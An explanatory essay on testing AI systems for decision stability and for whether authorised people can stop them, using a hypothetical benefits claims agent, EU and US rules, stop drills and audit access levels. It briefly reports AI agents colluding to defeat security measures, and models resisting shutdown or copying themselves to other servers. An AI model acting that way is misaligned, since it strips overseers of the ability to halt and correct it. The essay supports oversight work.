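# Testing whether an AI system's decisions are stable and whether it can be stopped, without judging whether its outputs are correct

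## What the two tests ask, and why neither needs the right answer

Stability tests and stop tests both examine an AI system without judging whether its outputs are correct. In a stability test, an inspector gives the system the same case twice, the second time with a small change that should make no difference, and compares the results. In a stop test, an authorised person orders the system to stop, and the inspector records what it continues to do. No established discipline joins the two. Stability testing grew out of software testing and research on how machine-learning models cope with altered inputs. Stop testing comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with machinery whose failure can injure people. Researchers who evaluate AI systems now borrow from older fields. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026)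 derives twelve measures of AI behaviour from practice in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry.

### A claims agent, and the terms

A hypothetical benefits office uses an AI agent, meaning a language model that can operate software tools as well as write text. The agent reads a claim and its supporting documents, looks up the claimant's record, and approves the claim, refuses it or refers it to a human caseworker. When it approves a claim, it sends an instruction to the payment system, and the money goes out that evening.

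The agent's *decision* is the output or action that has consequences, which here is to approve, refuse or refer. The wording around it does not count, so two refusals with differently phrased letters are the same decision. If the agent also sets the sum, two approvals for different sums are different decisions.

A *perturbation* is a small, deliberate change to an input. The inspector might rewrite a date of birth from 3 April 1961 to 1961-04-03, or shuffle the order of the supporting documents. *Decision stability* is the degree to which the decision stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Some small changes should matter. If a claimant's declared savings are £3 below the legal limit, adding £5 should change the decision, and an agent that ignored the £5 would be at fault.

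Some engineers define instability more broadly. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) defines it only by how much the output changes when the input changes a little. Its example is a display that turns green above 50% and red otherwise, so it flickers when readings hover around 50%. By that definition, any benefit with a savings limit is unstable near the limit, because the law sets a sharp cutoff there. An inspector of the claims agent accepts that cutoff and so needs the narrower definition.

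Larwood and colleagues ask separately about variability, meaning whether the same input gets the same response each time. Language models often fail this test. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off wherever the provider allowed it, and still found that agents able to complete a task often failed it on some runs. The inspector has to know about this *run-to-run variation*, differences in decision when the input hasn't changed, before attributing a changed decision to a date format.

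In the second test, an AI system has *halted* when it starts no new actions and none of its earlier actions is still taking effect. Suppose a supervisor presses stop at 16:00, when twelve approved payments are waiting in a queue. The AI system stops starting new actions within a second, but the payment system releases the twelve payments at 18:00. Unless somebody cancels the queue before then, the AI system doesn't halt until 18:00, when the last payment has gone through.

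### The oracle problem

In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. For the claims agent, the obvious oracle would be an answer key that lists the right decision for each claim, but often no such key exists. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of testing software when nobody can say what the correct output is. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the "ground truth" as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases.

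Even without knowing the right answer, a tester can check whether a program's answers are consistent with each other. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, used the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can readily check that the route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from *a* to *c* must equal the distance from *c* to *a*, so a tester can ask for both and compare them. The tester can also pick a point on the route, ask for the distance of each leg separately, and check whether the two add up to the total. Chen and colleagues planted a fault in such a program and showed how these checks expose it.

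Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the idea in general form. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's output on input *x*. The tester looks for a relation P between inputs that guarantees a relation Q between the right answers, whatever those answers are, and then checks that

P(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) implies Q(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …).

For the claims agent, P might be "the same claim with its dates in another notation" and Q "the same decision". If the outputs break Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the tester cannot tell which. Fluri and colleagues tested bail decisions using a different relation, that a longer or more serious criminal record should never help a suspect. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, the records of 1,560 suspects along with altered versions. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record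 but changed that decision when the record got worse. The researchers could identify these inconsistencies without deciding whether any of the 78 suspects deserved bail.

The same reasoning gives a minimum number of errors. Suppose the inspector runs 1,000 claims through the agent in two date notations and the decision differs on 100 of them. If each claim has one right decision, each of those 100 pairs contains at least one mistake, so at least 100 of the 2,000 decisions, or 5%, are wrong. Finding no differences would not give a maximum, because all 2,000 decisions could still be wrong. Where the benefit rules leave a caseworker enough discretion to defend either an approval or a referral, a difference does not prove an error, but it still shows that a claimant's outcome depended on how somebody wrote a date.

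A stop test avoids the oracle problem more directly. Barr and colleagues count as an observation anything a tester can measure about a running system, including database contents and the timing of events. The claims agent's inspector needs a clock and the payment ledger. A payment that goes out forty seconds after the stop order counts against the system whether or not the claimant was entitled to it.

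Both tests still require judgement. Someone who knows the benefit rules must confirm that date notation never affects entitlement, and someone must decide which events count as the system still acting. But one judgement about dates covers every claim in the sample, while an answer key needs a separate judgement for each claim. The changes that the decision must withstand are called the *perturbation class*, which is easier to define for dates than for wording. Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand and acknowledged that some might still be read differently.

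### Stable, stoppable and correct are three different things

Four versions of the claims agent show how the properties come apart.

The first system refuses every claim. It does perfectly on both tests, because no perturbation can change its decisions and it has no payments in the queue when the stop order comes. But if 600 of 1,000 claimants are entitled to the benefit, it is wrong 600 times, and the office would do better without it.

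The second system is right on 95% of 1,000 claims in either date notation. But the 50 claims it gets wrong in one notation are different from the 50 it gets wrong in the other, so changing the notation changes 100 decisions. Measuring only accuracy would not reveal these changes.

A third version decides 99% of claims correctly, but its stop button only closes the operator's window, and the process keeps approving and paying claims. The fourth halts within two seconds and leaves the queue empty, but it approves a claim in the morning and refuses an identical one in the afternoon.

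A common way of measuring robustness would miss the second version's fault. Rabanser and colleagues divide a system's accuracy after a change by its accuracy before it. This agent would get the highest possible score, 95/95 or 1, even though a tenth of its decisions changed. Their calculation also needs an answer key, which a direct comparison of decisions does not. Their results still suggest that date notation may not be the most likely source of trouble. Most of the models they tested kept their accuracy when data formats and field names changed, while rewording the instructions affected some models much more than others. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording changed whether the answer was right for up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of the sets of reworded questions contained conflicting answers. The second figure can be higher because a model may replace one wrong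 answer with another, as when a claims agent refuses a valid claim in one wording and refers it in the next.

Even very capable systems can be inconsistent. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player, should rate a position without pawns or castling the same when the board is rotated or mirrored, since neither changes the game. Fluri and colleagues found positions where doing so changed its estimate of a player's chances by up to 69%. Such cases were rare, but rare cases still add up in a system that makes millions of decisions.

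It is harder to say how often stability and correctness diverge in practice. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), however, points to a connection. Agents that reliably chose the same tools in the same order got 90.2% of tasks right, against 61.2% for less consistent agents. The values that agents passed to those tools varied more, and this variation had no significant link to success, but it could still matter in a payment system, where one of those values is the amount of money.

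Some of the connection between consistency and accuracy comes from easy tasks, which agents tend to get right and handle the same way each time. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents were right 82–87% of the time on tasks they approached consistently, against 41–65% on tasks they approached inconsistently. Among the hard tasks, however, 52 of 61 consistent results were wrong under one scoring rule. Consistent results did better again under a different rule, so the 52 are weak evidence that consistency does harm, but they do show that an agent can steadily repeat an answer that an examiner marks wrong. An inspector can therefore reasonably treat instability as a warning sign, but stability is poor evidence of accuracy. None of this research addresses stopping, and Rabanser and colleagues' twelve measures don't include whether anyone can halt the agent.

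*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026), an argument paper that reports no new experiment, explains why a better score would not close the gap. A spam filter or a credit-risk model turns one input into one output and leaves the next step to a person. An agent takes a series of actions, and each can change the situation it meets next. Let M be the score an evaluator gives an agent, and φ some property the evaluator cares about, such as robustness. If there are two agents A and B with M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B), then M does not identify φ, and the evaluator needs a further test whose result differs whenever φ differs. This happens, for example, when two claims agents both score 95% but only one changes its decisions with the date notation.

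Cherep and colleagues would keep performance tests, which they regard as effective wherever the score identifies the property in question. They also want more from behavioural tests than an inspector needs here, including ways to infer an agent's strategy from its actions. One of their examples is still useful. A customer-service agent that refunds every complaint is probably following a script, as its unvarying behaviour suggests. An inspector could detect the agent that refuses every claim in the same way, by noticing that a thousand different claims had all produced the same decision.

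### Why an inspector would want the separation

It is hard to know the right answer to a benefit claim. Caseworkers disagree with each other, and tribunals overturn their decisions, sometimes years later. Some errors are never discovered. Fluri and colleagues note that nobody can check a prediction that a suspect will reoffend if the suspect is in jail. Similarly, a wrongful refusal may go unnoticed if the claimant does not appeal. The inspector may also not be allowed to see the evidence behind a refusal, such as medical files or fraud checks.

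Writing an answer key also takes time. If a qualified caseworker needs 20 minutes to decide a claim properly, a key for 2,000 claims takes about 667 hours. A computer can compare 2,000 pairs of decisions in moments. An inspector with a background in software may also lack the expertise to decide a disability claim and, whatever the law requires of the office, may have no authority to do so. That inspector can still report that the agent's decision changed because of a date, or that the agent paid twelve people after a supervisor had told it to stop.

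### The case against

A stable, stoppable system can keep doing harm until someone stops it. Suppose the claims agent handles 400 claims a day and refuses 40 valid ones because it misapplies the rule on part-time earnings. It refuses them however the dates are written or the claims are worded, and it halts two seconds after anyone asks. Over 90 working days it turns away 3,600 people who were entitled to the money, and neither test gives anyone a reason to stop it.

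Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing the wrong goals, and that an organisation might use good scores on their reliability measures to justify deploying a system too early. Fluri and colleagues say that a system can still have bugs when their checks find none.

Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that an agent's trustworthiness also depends on how it uses its knowledge to reach decisions, and he criticises studies that try to settle such questions by behavioural criteria. This is a strong objection to calling a system trustworthy because it passed the tests. It has less force against an inspector who claims only that the decisions did not change under the stated perturbations and that payments stopped within the stated time, since both claims are about behaviour.

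The part-time workers needed a check of correctness, which could have been small. The fault affects one claim in ten, so a random sample of 50 claims would miss it entirely with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 20 minutes a claim, checking the sample would take a caseworker about 17 hours.

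## What laws and bills require, and who may order a stop

An inspector usually tests whether a system meets a requirement that a law, a contract or a regulator has already set. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both stopping and stability. Article 14 requires a way to stop the system, and Article 15 requires robustness. In the United States, the comparable rules are still proposals, and most of them concern stopping.

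### The European AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that decide, for a public authority, who is eligible for public benefits. The claims agent would therefore be high-risk if its office were in the EU.

Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider (the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market) must enable the people who oversee it to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define *safe state*, but engineers use the term for a condition in which a halted system leaves no dangerous or half-finished work behind. If the claims agent stops after sending an approval letter but before instructing the payment system, the state is not safe, because the claimant is waiting for money that nobody is going to send. The Act limits the provider's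 duty to what is "appropriate and proportionate". A provider might argue that a simple system does not need a stop button, but this would be hard to argue for an agent that pays out public money.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. It also requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from people or other systems. A claim with dates in an unusual notation is plausibly one of these. But "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" don't specify how many decisions may change. If a change of notation alters 100 decisions out of 1,000, the inspector can't tell from Article 15 alone whether the agent complies.

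Neither article contains the numbers a test would need. Article 15 sets no maximum *flip rate*, the share of pairs of original and perturbed inputs on which the decision differs. Article 14 sets no maximum *stop latency*, the time from the stop request to the halt, so a system that halts in two seconds and one that takes two hours might both comply. Neither article specifies a number of trials, so a provider could press the stop button once and report that it worked.

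Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are defined beforehand and suit the system's purpose. The inspector can ask for those thresholds and when the provider set them. If the provider of the claims agent had set a maximum flip rate of 2%, an agent that changed 10% of its decisions would fail by the provider's own standard. If the provider chose a limit of 12% after measuring 10%, the inspector should disregard that limit.

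Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, also find that the Act gives providers detailed duties but little practical guidance. Together with staff at a bank, they turned Articles 9 to 15 into a list of questions for a provider whose recruitment system uses another company's language model. That provider is responsible for the finished system's compliance, although the model's supplier may hold much of the technical information needed to prove it. The company that sells the claims agent could likewise have to answer for the agent's robustness without knowing exactly how the underlying model works.

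The Union intended harmonised standards to fill in the detail. Once the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the Union's *Official Journal*, regulators presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Their plan put human oversight and robustness into separate parts of one standard, so an inspector who runs both tests will need both parts. Until published standards set limits, the inspector has to agree on limits with whoever commissions the inspection.

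The delay also led to an amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, that postponed the duties on high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Even then, the Act lets providers of benefit systems assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to check the claims agent before it goes into use. The first independent test may therefore be one that the benefits office pays for.

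The Act gives several parties the power to stop the system, but some can act much faster than others. The office, as the organisation using the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also suspend use when it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A national market surveillance authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and can allow it up to 15 working days to do so. At 400 claims a day, the agent could decide 6,000 claims in that time, so the office has to rely on its own staff in an emergency.

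### California's order and the recommendations that followed

On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which applies to frontier models, the most capable AI models. Its preamble refers to AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat the security measures of the companies running them. Asianet Newsable reported in *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* that the order gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend whether the law should require an emergency shutoff. The agencies also had to consider whether an independent organisation should keep verifying that the shutoff works. The order itself does not require anyone to install a shutoff.

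In 2024 Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, according to CBS News (*Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). This time he asked experts to settle what the requirement would mean. He said a kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", The Tribune reported (*California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*).

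The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The report appeared on 16 November, and Newsom's office promoted it two days later in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

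Under California's proposal, the company would have to act first, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not contain a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model, UA.News reported in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Their order would take effect immediately, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed.

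These recommendations would require more evidence than Article 14 does. According to the CalMatters article *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut a model down in an emergency. The procedures would cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access, in coordination with the cloud companies whose computers run the model. Independent testers would check these procedures periodically and, according to Al Bayan, would look for models that resist shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. The report acknowledges that a model already running on outside servers would be hard to disable.

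Whoever pays the tester may influence the result. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, CalMatters reported. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. The same problem could arise at the benefits office if the seller of the claims agent chose the inspector.

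The recommendations have no legal force, and California currently has no power to order the kind of shutdown the report describes. Its legislators could propose bills from 7 December 2026, when they returned to Sacramento, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with them to turn the report into law.

Even if California gains that power, it is unlikely to use it against a benefits office whose agent pays the wrong people, since the recommendations concern catastrophes. But if the claims agent runs on a frontier model and California shuts that model down, the agent stops too, perhaps halfway through a claim. The agent's inspector should therefore find out what condition the agent is left in when someone outside the office cuts off the model.

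### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced three relevant bills in 2026. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from late July that Democratic congressman Ted Lieu promoted. Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* on 15 September that the bill would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, and that it was still in committee.

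The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced that same day, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. It could be the most useful of the three bills to the inspector of a claims agent, because it concerns agents in general and might produce the test methods that the European articles lack.

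Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September, saying that humans must remain in control of complex AI systems. Eight days earlier, the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill with the same name.

ITPro's account of these bills names no official who could order a stop and mentions no duty to test whether a stop would work. Both points matter particularly for the AI Kill Switch Act. A developer could maintain a shutoff for a product for years without ever using it, and nobody would know whether it worked. A duty to have a shutoff also does not settle who can make an unwilling developer use it.

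ITPro expected it might take months for President Trump to sign any such bill. More proposals followed in November. On the 23rd, Bureau of AI discussed three from California and Congress, none yet law, in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. It argued that writing an emergency power into law is the easy part, and that people also need to know what evidence triggers the power, who may use it and whether anyone has tried the procedure.

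Kiteworks, a data security software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals for a July report and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%, and it may benefit from a worrying figure. The 79% also includes any organisation that has a working stop but has never tested it, so the share with no stop at all could be much smaller.

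### How often the authority is missing

A stop can fail because the equipment doesn't work or because nobody present has the right to use it. In *The Law of Stop*, a September 2026 paper, Oren Perez tried to find out how often each happens. He collected 1,400 AI incidents and analyzed 1,213. According to Financial Express, roughly 80% of those had no usable stop, and in four out of five of the cases without one, the missing element was legal rather than technical.

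About 970 of the 1,213 incidents had no usable stop. The reason was legal in about 776 of them and technical in the other 194 or so. If Perez is right, better stop buttons alone would have helped in only about one in six of all the incidents.

Including the 187 incidents he left out could not reverse the main finding. The share of incidents without a usable stop would fall to 69% (970 of 1,400) if all 187 had one, and rise to 83% if none did.

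The selection of incidents is a bigger problem. An AI system that someone stops in time may cause no harm and never appear in a collection of incidents. The 80% therefore describes cases in which something went wrong, and the share among all AI systems in use could be much lower. The split between legal and technical gaps also depends on how Perez classified each incident, which the newspaper's account does not explain. If a company had neither a working switch nor anyone with the authority to order its use, he could have counted the case as either legal or technical. His figures are a good reason to test whether anyone has the authority to order a stop, but an inspector can't use them to estimate how likely a particular office is to lack it.

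Some of the experts Hall interviewed also attributed the difficulty to people and organisations. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, said that cutting off a system locally can be as simple as unplugging a cable, but that companies have little incentive to do it because they would lose money and competitive position. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that someone has to decide when a stop is warranted, perhaps before knowing all the facts.

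Even if the benefits office's stop button passes a technical test, an ordinary legal gap could mean that the office can't be sure of stopping the payments. The supervisor can press the button, but the contract might allow only the seller to suspend the service. The payment queue might belong to the finance department, so the supervisor has no right to cancel it. Or the document that grants the power to stop the agent might name a manager who left last year.

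### A drill that tests authority

An inspection therefore has to test who can order a stop as well as whether the stop mechanism works. The inspector can test the authority to order a stop with a timed drill, similar to a fire evacuation drill.

Before the drill, the inspector asks for the documents that give named people the power to stop the agent, cancel queued payments and restart the system. These may include the contract with the seller, the office's own rules and any written delegation of powers. The inspector and senior management agree on a date for the drill without telling the staff. The drill can use a test copy of the agent, so that no claimant is paid late, but it must use the real people and telephone numbers.

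In a drill, the inspector might hand a caseworker a card that reads, "The agent has just approved nine claims with no documents attached." The caseworker then does what they would do in a real emergency, while observers write down the times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:00 | The caseworker reads the card and looks for a number to call. |
| 16:04 | The caseworker calls the supervisor, who is on leave. |
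| 16:19 | The caseworker reaches the deputy, who can press stop but thinks that only the head of service may decide to. |
| 16:47 | The deputy reaches the head of service, who decides to stop the agent. |
| 16:49 | The deputy presses stop. Two seconds later, the agent has stopped starting new actions. |
| 17:25 | A finance officer cancels the payments still in the queue. |

The drill took 85 minutes from the alarm to the halt, whereas a test of the button alone would have recorded two seconds. For the first 49 minutes, staff looked for someone to authorise the stop. At 400 claims in an eight-hour day, the agent would have decided about 41 more claims in that time. After someone pressed the button, the stop latency was another 36 minutes, because the agent's earlier approvals could still take effect until the finance officer cancelled them.

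The payment system releases the money at 18:00, and the office needed 38 minutes after the decision to press stop and clear the queue, so the head of service had to decide by 17:22. If she had been in a meeting until 17:30, the payments would have gone out even if the stop button worked perfectly.

The inspector then compares what people did with what the documents allow. If the deputy had the power to stop the agent, the office has a training problem. Otherwise, the office could grant the deputy that power to avoid another delay like the 28 minutes spent finding the head of service. A standing instruction to finance to freeze the queue whenever someone stops the agent might prevent most of the other 36 minutes of delay.

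A drill on a weekday afternoon shows little about whether staff could stop the agent on a Sunday night, when it may still be running and the head of service may be asleep. The inspector should repeat the drill outside office hours, and again with the usual decision-maker unavailable. In another version, a stranger phones, claims to work for the seller and demands an immediate stop. Staff should check who is calling before they act, because a needless stop also harms people who are waiting for money to pay their rent.

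The drill should continue until someone restarts the agent. The inspector records who gives permission and what evidence that person asks for. If the contract lets the seller restart the agent without asking the office, the head of service can stop it at 16:49 and the seller can have it approving claims again at 17:00.

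## Preparing an inspection: the claim, the system and the access

A drill that tests authority needs little more than a card and a clock, but the technical tests take longer to prepare. Before running them, the inspector has to decide what to claim, which system to test, what access to ask for, where to run the tests and what result will count as a pass. The claim comes first because the other choices depend on it.

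### A claim that can fail

The claim "the system is robust" is too vague for any test result to contradict. If the claims agent changed 100 decisions out of 1,000, its seller could reply that 90% had stayed the same. A narrower claim would be "On first claims from people in part-time work, rewording the claimant's statement without changing its facts changes fewer than 2% of decisions." This names the cases, the perturbation class and the highest acceptable flip rate, so an agent that changed 100 decisions out of 1,000 would fail.

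A pass on this claim would not cover renewals or claims from people who are out of work. If those matter, the inspector needs to write and test separate claims about them. If nobody has set a limit, the office has to choose one, and it helps to express the percentage as a number of people. At 400 claims a day, 2% is eight people whose result depends on how they phrased their statement.

The stop claim could read: "When a supervisor presses stop during normal work, the agent halts within 60 seconds." Halting includes clearing the payment queue, which took finance 36 minutes in the drill, so the office would not meet this claim unless it linked the stop button to the queue.

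### From the test to the live system

An *assurance case* consists of a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects the two. The argument is the easiest to overlook. Suppose that in October the inspector rewords 1,000 claims and the agent's decision changes on eight. This is evidence about how a test copy of the agent handled those claims in October, but the office wants to know about the live agent in January. So the inspector has to argue that the copy behaves like the live agent, that the sample resembles the claims now arriving, and that nothing important has changed since October.

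For AI agents, this argument is the weakest part of the case, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026). The paper reviews 240 documented testing practices, identifies eight assumptions that testers make about the systems they test, and concludes that agents weaken all eight. A tester can still write a clear claim and collect sound evidence, but has less reason to expect that the system will behave in service as it did in the test.

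Several of these assumptions matter for the claims agent. Testers usually choose a system's inputs in advance, but the agent selects some of its own when it looks up records. If it opens a different record after a rewording, the inspector may not be able to tell whether the wording or the record changed the decision. Testers also often treat repeated trials as independent, but an agent works in a sequence of steps, and a small difference at the start can change every later step.

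An agent with memory can change without anyone declaring a change to the system, yet testers also assume that a result holds until someone does. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical naval system that keeps its own inferences from one watch to the next and mixes them with observations. Its behaviour shifts while its version number stays the same, so nobody retests it. A claims agent that received a few forged payslips from one employer in March might treat everyone who works there as suspect by June.

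Richard and colleagues reached these conclusions by reasoning from how agents and testing methods work. They ran no experiments and had no access to classified military practice. Their paper can therefore help identify where an argument might fail, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens. They think testers can still support narrow claims. For example, testers could confine an agent to a defined role, measure how much its behavior varies between runs, and check its most consequential actions against fixed rules before it carries them out. In the benefits office, one rule could be that the payment system rejects any instruction that arrives after a stop.

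### Identifying the system

The *test article* is the exact system that the inspector tests, and the language model is only one part of it. The inspector should record:

- the model's full version number, because a seller can replace a model and keep the product name;
- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives before each claim;
- the tools the agent can use, and what each one allows it to read or change;
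- the contents of its memory;
- the sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words.

A change to any of these can change decisions. If someone adds "refer any claim with a missing payslip" to the system prompt, hundreds of claims could move from refusal to referral.

Memory can also spoil a stability test. If the agent decides a claim and receives a reworded version five minutes later, it may repeat its first decision from memory, which would make the flip rate look too low. The inspector should therefore restore the same copy of the memory before every run. That copy should come from the live agent, because the agent deciding people's claims does not have an empty memory.

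The inspector then needs proof that the test article matches the system in use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that developers often modify a model after outside evaluators have tested it and before customers receive it. For files that the office holds, such as the prompt, tool definitions and settings, the inspector can compare hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from each file. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a proposal for arms control inspections, gives the example of the Book of Genesis, which is reduced to a 64-character hash. Even a small change to the text would produce a very different hash. Mittelsteadt warns that someone could still change the software straight after the inspection, so the inspector should compare the hashes again when the tests end, and the office should keep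 comparing them afterwards.

The model itself is harder to check because its supplier rarely hands over the file. Scher and Thiergart describe a protected area of a computer chip that could hash the model during testing and again during use without revealing its contents. In 2024 they thought this would take one to four years to develop, and they were unsure whether existing AI chips could resist tampering by a government. A benefits office faces less determined opponents, but it would still depend on the supplier to offer the service. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still lists verification without direct access as an open problem.

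Without such a service, the inspector can compare the test copy's behaviour with the live system's. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating an evaluation on the deployed model to see whether the results are similar enough. For the claims agent, the inspector could take 200 claims that the live agent decided yesterday and give them to the test copy, with the memory and records as they stood at the time. If the agent decides 0.5% of claims differently when given them again, about one of the 200 decisions should differ. If 15 differ, the copy is almost certainly not the system in use. A single difference would be reassuring but not conclusive, since a slightly altered version might also differ only once.

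### Choosing the access

Researchers usually classify access by how much of the model an evaluator can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. With black-box access, evaluators send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible words. White-box access lets evaluators inspect the whole model and retrain it.

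For a stop test, the systems around the model matter more than the model's internals. An inspector could study every number in the model and still not know whether the payment queue had emptied. The inspector of the claims agent should therefore also consider access to the agent's logs and operating environment.

| Access | Stability test | Stop test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Shows whether the decision changed. | Shows whether the agent still answers, but not what it is still doing. |
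| Queries and action logs | Also shows where two runs diverged, for example at a record search. | Shows which actions followed the stop, if the logs are complete. |
| Control of the operating environment | Lets the inspector restore the memory and keep the records constant. | Lets the inspector fill the queue, choose when to stop the agent and time the halt. |
| Model internals | May show how close a decision came to changing. | May help explain why a model interfered with a stop, but does not show whether payments went out. |

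An inspector can detect a changed decision using queries alone, but needs a lot of them. Running 1,000 claims twice in their original wording and once reworded takes 3,000 runs, or eight days if the seller allows 400 runs a day. Charnock and colleagues warn that such limits can leave evaluators with too few results to draw statistical conclusions. They report that two outside organisations had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The inspector should agree with the seller on the access, the time and the number of runs together.

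Action logs are useful only if they cover actions that continue after the agent's process has ended. A log written by the agent may end before the payment system releases the queued payments, so the inspector also needs the payment system's log.

Access to the model's internals could help an inspector spot a decision that nearly changed. A model that gave "approve" a probability of 51% is more likely to switch than one that gave it 99%. But this figure can mislead when an agent reasons through several steps, because the agent may end by giving a probability near 100% to a conclusion that depended on a nearly even choice at the start. For most inspections of the claims agent, control of the operating environment would be more useful than access to the model's internals.

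### How much to take on trust

An inspector also has to decide how far to rely on what the seller says. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models.

| Level | Time | What the auditors do |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Test one system, mainly through queries, and largely accept the company's statements. |
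| AAL-2 | Months | Gain some access to internals, interview staff, repeat some of the company's tests and check that the audited model is the deployed one. |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Monitor the company continuously, with full access to its models and authority to examine any area of concern. |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Look for deliberate deception, including by checking the computer hardware. |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They estimated its cost at $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2's at $1 million or more, both with very high uncertainty. Those estimates are for auditing a frontier AI company, and inspecting one agent in a benefits office should cost much less. The inspector could work mostly with queries, as at AAL-1, and add the AAL-2 check that the tested model is the deployed one. Even auditors at AAL-2 assume that the company isn't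 actively deceiving them, so the inspector would have to state the same assumption in the results.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. If the seller of the claims agent withheld the payment logs, the inspector could report that the stop claim was unproven. Accepting the seller's assurance that payments stop would defeat the purpose of the inspection.

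Treaty inspectors could not assume good faith. Mittelsteadt lists three obstacles for them: AI software is often too complex to understand, it runs without visible signs, and its owners want to keep it secret. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) add in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control has relied on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm.

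The stop test partly escapes this problem, because the inspector can measure payments without understanding the model. Treaty inspectors have worked in a similar way. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

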